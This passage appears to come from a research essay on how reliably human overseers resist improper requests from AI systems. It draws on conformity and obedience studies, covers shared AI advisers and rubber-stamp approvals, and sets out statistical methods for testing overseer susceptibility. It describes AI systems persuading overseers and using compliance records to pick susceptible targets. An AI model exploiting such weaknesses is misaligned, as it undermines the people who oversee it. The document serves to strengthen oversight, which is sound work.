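Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables parts meant to back each other up, such as a flood that stops both a pump and its spare. For two overseers, the common cause could be a misleading document that both read, a manager who presses both for a quick decision, or advice from the same AI model.

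Suppose two reviewers each ask the same AI assistant about every request. The assistant wrongly recommends approving 2% of improper requests, and each reviewer follows a wrong recommendation half the time but refuses all other improper requests. Each reviewer therefore complies with 1% of improper requests, as in the even staff. But both comply with 0.5% of them, 50 times the rate for independent reviewers. Testing one reviewer at a time would not reveal this difference.

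Direct evidence on reviewers who share an AI adviser is lacking, but in the Anthropic analyst trial, analysts usually followed the agent, and its choices varied little between runs when it had no assigned preference. Two reviewers who consult separate copies of a model may therefore get much the same advice and follow it. The problem would be worse if the same model had also made the request they were reviewing.

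Seeing another person's decision can also influence people. The review *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes an experiment by Beran and colleagues in which trainees practised putting a needle into a model of a knee. Most put it in the wrong place when they saw needle holes there, apparently left by someone else. In another experiment, most medical and nursing students reported incorrect vital signs after hearing others, who were secretly working with the researchers, report the same values. A second approver who can see that the first has approved may add much less protection than an independent check would.

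AI companions can have a similar effect. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes an experiment in which 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI persuader. In three of the four groups, a second AI agent joined the discussion as someone else to be persuaded. Participants changed their attitudes more when this agent was persuaded halfway through, especially if it had chatted with them beforehand, and less when it stayed unconvinced. Deciding to eat regular meals is very different from deciding to lift a restriction, but the result is a reason to hide an AI reviewer's verdict from human reviewers until they have decided.

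### Company and consultation

Colleagues can also make an overseer more likely to refuse. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a "learner", who was really an actor and received none. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment and counted how many people continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

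| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant alone with the experimenter | 25 of 40 |
| Two peers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two peers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| A peer gives the shocks while the participant does another task | 37 of 40 |

The peers were actors too. Their refusal cut obedience from 63% to 10%, while their encouragement raised it by an amount that could easily be due to chance. If overseers respond similarly, a visible refusal lowers the susceptibility of everyone who hears about it, which the reporting formula leaves out. An organisation could use this effect by promptly telling all its overseers when one of them refuses an improper request.

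In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants only had to read out words for a memory test while a peer gave the shocks that supposedly punished wrong answers. Almost all of them went along with it. A second approver may likewise go along with a decision because they feel that the person who made it first is responsible.

These experiments have serious weaknesses. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seemed sceptical about the set-up and that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond his script. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and Milgram designed them one by one instead of varying each feature systematically. However, later work has also found high obedience. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten buttons in a similar experiment.

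An AI system also lacks the authority of a scientist standing in the room. When Milgram's experimenter left and told people to carry on alone, only 9 of 40 went up to the maximum shock. But a study of nurses found that people can obey an authority who isn't present.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and his colleagues, in which a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. Posing as a doctor none of them had met, he told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually a placebo. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the ward had not authorised the drug, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 began to comply before an observer stopped them.

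About half of those 21 said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the excessive dose, and the others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse. These were different people in another hospital, and most were students, so the gap between the two results does not show exactly how far nurses misjudge themselves. It is still a reason to distrust overseers' predictions of their own behavior.

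In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a version closer to ordinary hospital practice. Their caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give it.

With so few nurses, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 33%, still well below Hofling's result. As Simply Psychology points out, the study cannot show which change made the difference. The colleagues may have contributed, but Rank and Jacobson also changed the drug and the doctor, and nurses who knew Valium could recognise the overdose for themselves. Hospitals had also changed between the two studies.

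A later experiment suggests that having colleagues present is not enough to stop people from following a bad order. Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017), in *Errors During Resuscitation*, observed 48 hospital teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerous heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect order, and half of the teams followed it. Simply Psychology reports that teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and the actor behaved more hierarchically. All the members of a team heard the same authority, so their agreement was a much weaker check than the same number of separate decisions.

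### False alarms, delay and routine approval

Both safeguards take time and attention. The company that Lain and colleagues studied received 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the test over 15 months, from about 21,000 employees. About half of those emails were harmless and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of the reports, which left staff with the small burden of checking about 1.5 a day. Employees kept reporting throughout the study.

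Reports about AI systems could contain far more false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is improper, and overseers report 10% of improper requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Only about one report in 100 would then concern an improper request. Investigators might start to dismiss reports, which would undermine the assumption that one report is enough. Software could help here too, but it could introduce another shared influence if it relied on the same AI model as the system under investigation.

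Second approvals cause delay. If a system makes 500 requests a day and each takes a second reviewer five minutes, the reviews take about 42 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving requests without reading them. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* found that nurses typically checked doctors' orders in pairs, but sometimes skipped the check on busy wards and followed routine. They also tended to conceal orders they had carried out wrongly, which suggests that fear of punishment can weaken reporting too.

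A second reviewer reduces the risk much less if they often approve requests without looking. If they do this for half of all requests, the even pair's chance of complying rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, so adding the second reviewer only halves the risk.

Reviewers may also take less care because they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes. If each reviewer would comply 1% of the time when deciding alone, and the two decide independently, requiring both to approve is safer as long as each one's chance of complying stays below 10%, since 10% × 10% is 1%. A second approval would therefore still reduce the risk even if it made each reviewer several times more likely to comply.

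Laboratory studies of corruption offer some evidence that a two-person rule can backfire. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found that requiring two people to decide together increased corrupt behaviour in an experimental game. *Do two bribe less than one?*, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), applied the rule to the people offering bribes. It had no effect when they played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Players in these games could gain from corruption, whereas most overseers would gain nothing from a breach. The joint decision in Schikora's game also gave each person a chance to persuade the other. Asking each approver to decide privately before they confer would remove that chance.

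## How to measure susceptibility at the extreme

Nobody has measured how often overseers comply with improper requests or report them, or how much overseers differ. Existing persuasion experiments cannot provide these measurements because they were designed to measure averages, and very different patterns can produce the same average. If opinions shift by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved 10 points, or one person in ten may have moved 100 points while the rest did not move.

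### What a comparison of groups leaves open

Publishing every participant's final rating would rule out some patterns of individual effects, but not all. Suppose half of the comparison group finish at 40 and half at 60, while half of those who talked with an AI model finish at 50 and half at 70. The conversation may have raised everyone's rating by 10 points, or it may have moved people who would have finished at 40 up to 70 and people who would have finished at 60 down to 50. Both cases produce the same ratings and the same average gain. Experimenters see each person's final rating either with persuasion or without it, never both, so they cannot match the ratings in one group to those in the other.

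Economists met this problem when they evaluated social programmes. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith) showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a programme's average effect, not the median effect or the distribution of effects. It does determine the distribution if everyone responds in the same way, but whether overseers do is in dispute. *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997) found that people's responses differed substantially, and that the standard mathematical limits on the distribution were "not very informative".

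Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, developed ways to estimate such limits from experimental data. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, Fan and Park (2009), in *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets*, give exact formulas. If the average effect is μ and both groups' outcomes have standard deviation σ, the largest possible share of people who moved by more than some larger amount δ is

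2 − 2Φ((δ − μ)/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With an average effect of 10 points and a standard deviation of 30, anywhere from none to about 50% of people could have moved more than 50 points. As many as 87% could have moved away from the AI's position. Real experiments can leave ranges just as wide. In a field experiment on pawnshop loans, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) could establish only that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited, on one measure, from a structured payment plan.

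Persuasion studies can do better than this, because participants also rate the statement before the conversation. If people who gave the same first rating had final ratings with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 30, at most 4.6% of them could have moved more than 50 points. That is a large improvement, but up to one person in 22 could still be very suggestible, and even one in 100 can matter on a staff of overseers.

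Group comparisons are more informative about yes-or-no acts, provided few people do the act without persuasion. Suppose 3% of people approve something when an AI system asks them to, compared with 2% of people who get a neutral version of the request. The AI system's request then changed the decision of between 1% and 3% of people. The formula for continuous outcomes would allow any share from 1% to 100%, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the correction for yes-or-no outcomes. When nobody would do the act unasked, the compliance rate is the share of people whose decision the request changed. But it doesn't show whether a few people were almost certain to comply or everyone had a small chance of complying.

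### Approaching the same people twice

Approaching each person twice can distinguish these cases. The average susceptibility is 1% in every row of the next table, so about 100 of 10,000 people would comply if each were approached once. The middle row uses the moderate spread extrapolated from phishing tests.

| Population | Never comply | Comply once | Comply twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the even staff | 9,801 | 198 | 1 |
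| Moderate spread | 9,803 | 194 | 3 |
| Like the uneven staff | 9,825 | 150 | 25 |

In a population like the even staff, 0.01% of people comply twice, compared with 0.25% in one like the uneven staff. A fairly small test can detect this difference. Among 2,000 people, the chance that two or more comply twice is about 96% if the population is like the uneven staff and about 2% if it is like the even staff.

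The moderate spread is much harder to detect. A test of 20,000 people, each approached twice, would have about a three-in-four chance of distinguishing it from equal susceptibility. Approaching 1,000 people ten times each would do about as well with a quarter of the approaches, because ten approaches to one person form 45 pairs in which that person could comply both times.

Varying the time between approaches can show whether susceptibility lasts. In the earlier example of temporary vulnerability, everyone has a 1% chance each month of being in a state in which they comply half the time. If people were approached twice in the same month, 0.25% would comply both times, but if the approaches were in different months, only 0.0025% would. If susceptibility were fixed, the interval would make no difference. A test should therefore approach some people twice in quick succession and others several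 months apart.

These calculations assume that the first approach does not change how people respond to the second. It clearly did in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. Among participants who disagreed with the AI, the share persuaded by the AI that was always right rose from 80% in the first discussion to 95% in the fourth, while the share persuaded by the AI that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35%. Testers can look for such effects by giving a randomly chosen group something innocuous in place of the first request. If that group responds to the second request differently from everyone else, the first request changed how people responded. However, the comparison shows only the average effect, so greater readiness among those who complied with the first request could cancel out greater caution among those who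 refused.

### How many people a clean test needs

Even if nobody complies in a test, other people might. If each person complies with probability p, the chance that none of n people comply is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the compliance rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

Suppose a company approaches all 300 of its overseers once and nobody complies. The 95% upper confidence limit on the compliance rate is then about 1%. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of at least one compliance in another round would be 95%. That chance is the same for a staff of any size, so one round without compliance is very weak evidence that the next will have none.

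For a staff of 100 to have a 1% chance of any compliance in one round, average susceptibility must be no higher than 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 30,000 participants, none of whom complies. If one did, the upper limit would rise to about 0.016%, and the testers would need about 47,000 participants in total to bring it back down. The AISI study of 19 models had more than 76,000 participants, so samples this large are possible for paid conversations about politics. But very few organisations have 30,000 overseers, and if companies pooled their results, they would learn the average across all of them, which could hide a serious problem at one company.

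Approaching 3,000 people ten times each gives a weaker upper limit than approaching 30,000 people once each. If none of the 3,000 complied, testers could conclude that at most 0.1% of people would comply at least once in ten approaches. But that 0.1% might comply every time. The average compliance rate for a single approach would then also be 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 100 staff would comply would be almost 10%. Repeated approaches are an efficient way to learn how susceptibility varies from person to person, but setting a low upper limit requires testing many different people.

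If the system approaches each person only once, the rule's limit is valid however unevenly susceptibility is spread across the population, because the chance that anyone in a randomly hired staff complies depends only on the population's average. The limit does not cover repeated approaches. If everyone had a 0.01% chance of complying with each approach, a system that approached 100 people ten times each would have almost a 10% chance of success. To cover that case, testers would have to approach 30,000 people ten times each.

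Good reporting makes the task much easier. If overseers report 10% of improper requests, and the first report stops the system, an organisation can tolerate an average susceptibility of about 0.1% and still keep the chance of a breach near 1%. To show that susceptibility is that low, it needs to test about 3,000 people and find that none comply, instead of 30,000. The same 3,000 people could be used to measure a 10% reporting rate to within about one percentage point. An organisation with a limited testing budget may therefore learn more by checking that reports arrive and that someone acts on them than by trying to prove that almost nobody complies.

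### Recruiting susceptible people

Researchers can observe more compliance with fewer participants by recruiting people who are likely to comply. Researchers who study AI models use a version of this called importance sampling, in which they make a rare event more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more frequent, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

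Their work also shows why a single trial misleads. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

The correction works because researchers can calculate how probable any answer is under both versions of the model, but nobody can calculate how much more likely a recruited volunteer is to be susceptible than a randomly chosen overseer. Testers can still weight a group's results by its share of the workforce, if they know that share. Suppose 1% of a workforce has previously fallen for a serious fraud, and 30 of 300 such people comply in a test. This group alone adds about 0.1 percentage points to the workforce's average compliance rate, ten times the 0.01% target.

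A bad result of this kind is therefore informative with only 300 people tested, but a good result is much less informative. If nobody in the group complied, testers would know no more about the other 99% of the workforce than before, and would still need to test about 30,000 of them. Importance sampling similarly requires that the altered model be able to produce every harmful answer the original could. An overseer who is susceptible for a reason no recruiter thought of will be missing from the sample, and weighting the results can't correct for that. There could be many such overseers, because questionnaires and statistical models predict susceptibility poorly.

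### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Another way to estimate rare risks is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to try to predict whether an AI model that behaved safely in a small test would fail somewhere among a much larger number of queries. The chance of at least one bad answer follows the same formula as the chance that at least one staff member complies.

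They estimated the probability p that each test query would produce the bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher. For the riskiest queries, the points often lay close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to forecast the score of the worst query in a set up to 1,000 times larger.

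In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 72% of the time. It underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones, Tong and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

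To apply the method to people, researchers would treat each overseer as a query and use a small sample to forecast the susceptibility of the most susceptible member of a large workforce. The main obstacle is that a person will tolerate only a few attempts, whereas a model can be asked the same question thousands of times without remembering. Suppose 1,000 employees all have the 5.7% click rate that Lain and colleagues recorded, and each receives eight test emails. The worst performer would typically click three or four times and so appear to have a click rate of 38% to 50%. A line fitted to the highest scores would then mostly reflect luck. If a request succeeds only 1% of the time, most people would never comply during testing, so their estimated probability would be zero and their score would be minus infinity.

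Testers could instead measure how close people came to complying, for example by asking them how likely they would be to grant a request. But the hospital studies of nurses give reason to distrust people's predictions of their own behavior.

Even accurate scores might not be enough. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimates of extremes use only the few most extreme observations, so a test of 1,000 people might provide ten useful data points. It also notes that AI weather models predict record-breaking events worse than physical models, which can use the laws of fluid motion. No comparable laws describe human compliance.

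A sample may also include no overseers of the most susceptible type. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of input. They tested this on users' toxic prompts, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

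The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures become predictable, but an employer cannot do this with people. If one person in 1,000 is highly susceptible, a test of 500 people will include no such person about 61% of the time. Even a line that fits the results well would then describe only ordinary employees. Extrapolation can give early warning of a high risk, but a low forecast does not justify skipping other safeguards.

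### Stand-in tasks and simulated people

Experimenters cannot let people cause real breaches, so they substitute harmless acts such as signing a petition or installing an app. It is hard to know how the rate of these acts compares with the rate of real breaches. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one area did not reliably predict results in the other two, although the design was similar in all three. There is even less reason to expect that donating part of a bonus predicts approving unsafe code.

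An organisation can bring a test closer to real conditions by running a drill, in which an improper request arrives through the normal approval queue but approving it grants no real access. Overseers then face the same decision they would in a real case, while doing their usual jobs among their colleagues. But drills can cover only requests that the testers thought of, and testers cannot ethically apply the most damaging forms of pressure, so the measured rate of improper approvals may be too low. Staff who know about drills may also start to assume that a strange request is probably a test. Some will refuse it more readily, while others may approve it because they think nothing is at stake.

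Language models can simulate millions of people cheaply, and simulated people cannot be harmed in the way that human participants can. Akbulut and colleagues warn that such tests are only as good as the simulation. In their simulated conversations about policy, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real participants, probably because the simulated people behaved differently.

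If a million simulated employees all resisted persuasion, the rule of three would give a tiny upper limit on the rate of susceptibility, but only for the simulated population. A language model that imitates typical employees may never produce the one who is exhausted, in debt or sincerely convinced, and all the simulated employees would share the model's errors. Simulation is more useful for finding faults in a test before real people take part.

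### Consent, deception and records

The more people know about a test, the less it resembles a real approach, so researchers who work with volunteers usually compromise on how much they tell them. Jones and colleagues said in their consent form that the study required some deception, and later gave participants the correct answers to all the questions. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video and written explanation, followed by a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. A Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their experiments.

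Employees are in a weaker position than volunteers because refusing an employer's test may seem risky. When overseers take the job, the employer can tell them that there will be unannounced drills, what kinds of requests the drills may include, and that they won't be punished for complying with those requests. This warning will make some people more careful. If the drills continue for as long as people do the job, that extra care is part of normal working conditions and the results remain relevant. If the drills stop after one round, the results may overstate how safe the staff will be a year later.

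Excluding people from a study to protect them can also remove those whose responses matter most. Researchers have good reason to exclude people who are ill, grieving or recovering from fraud, since a manipulative conversation could hurt them. Akbulut and colleagues left tests on vulnerable groups to future research. But overseers keep working when they are ill or grieving, so a report should state whom the testers excluded and should not claim that its upper limit on susceptibility applies to them.

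The most serious danger is the record of who complied, because an AI system or an outside attacker could use it to choose a target. In the uneven staff, a person who complied once has about a 25% chance of complying with the next approach, compared with 1% for a random colleague. Under the moderate spread, the chance is about 3%. The 25% and 3% figures are the double-compliance rate divided by the single-compliance rate, so the two-approach test also measures how much its records would help someone choose a target.

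An employer might want the names of those who complied, to restrict their access. But over many rounds, the highly susceptible person in the uneven staff would account for only half the cases of compliance, and in the even staff nobody who complied would be highly susceptible. Acting on one round's result would therefore penalise many ordinary people, and might teach everyone else to conceal mistakes. For most organisations, it would be safer to have an outside tester use random codes to link each person's responses, report only the totals and then destroy the codes.

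### What a test report should publish

A report that gave the following results would let readers estimate the risk for a staff of a different size, or with different safeguards.

| Result | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Number of people approached, number who did the act, and the rate in a comparison group |
| Variation between and within people | How many people complied never, once, twice or more, and how this changed with the time between approaches |
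| Results by number of approaches | Share complying at each approach, and share who had complied at least once by then |
| Upper limit | The 95% limit, based on the number of people rather than the number of approaches |
| Reporting rate | Share who reported, how soon, and whether they had already complied |
| Differences from overseers | Participants' jobs, training, exclusions and familiarity with the system, and what they stood to lose |

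Studies should report compliance rates as percentages, because an odds ratio of two could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 46%. In an office of 100 people, that could mean one more person complying or 16 more. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios but give the underlying counts in their appendices.

Some of the missing analysis may not need new experiments. Jones and colleagues have published anonymised data in which each participant had five conversations, so other researchers could check whether the same people were persuaded repeatedly, after allowing for the different questions and advisers. Data on forbidden requests would need more protection. Testers can publish rates for broad kinds of request and share the messages that worked only with people who need them to check the test.
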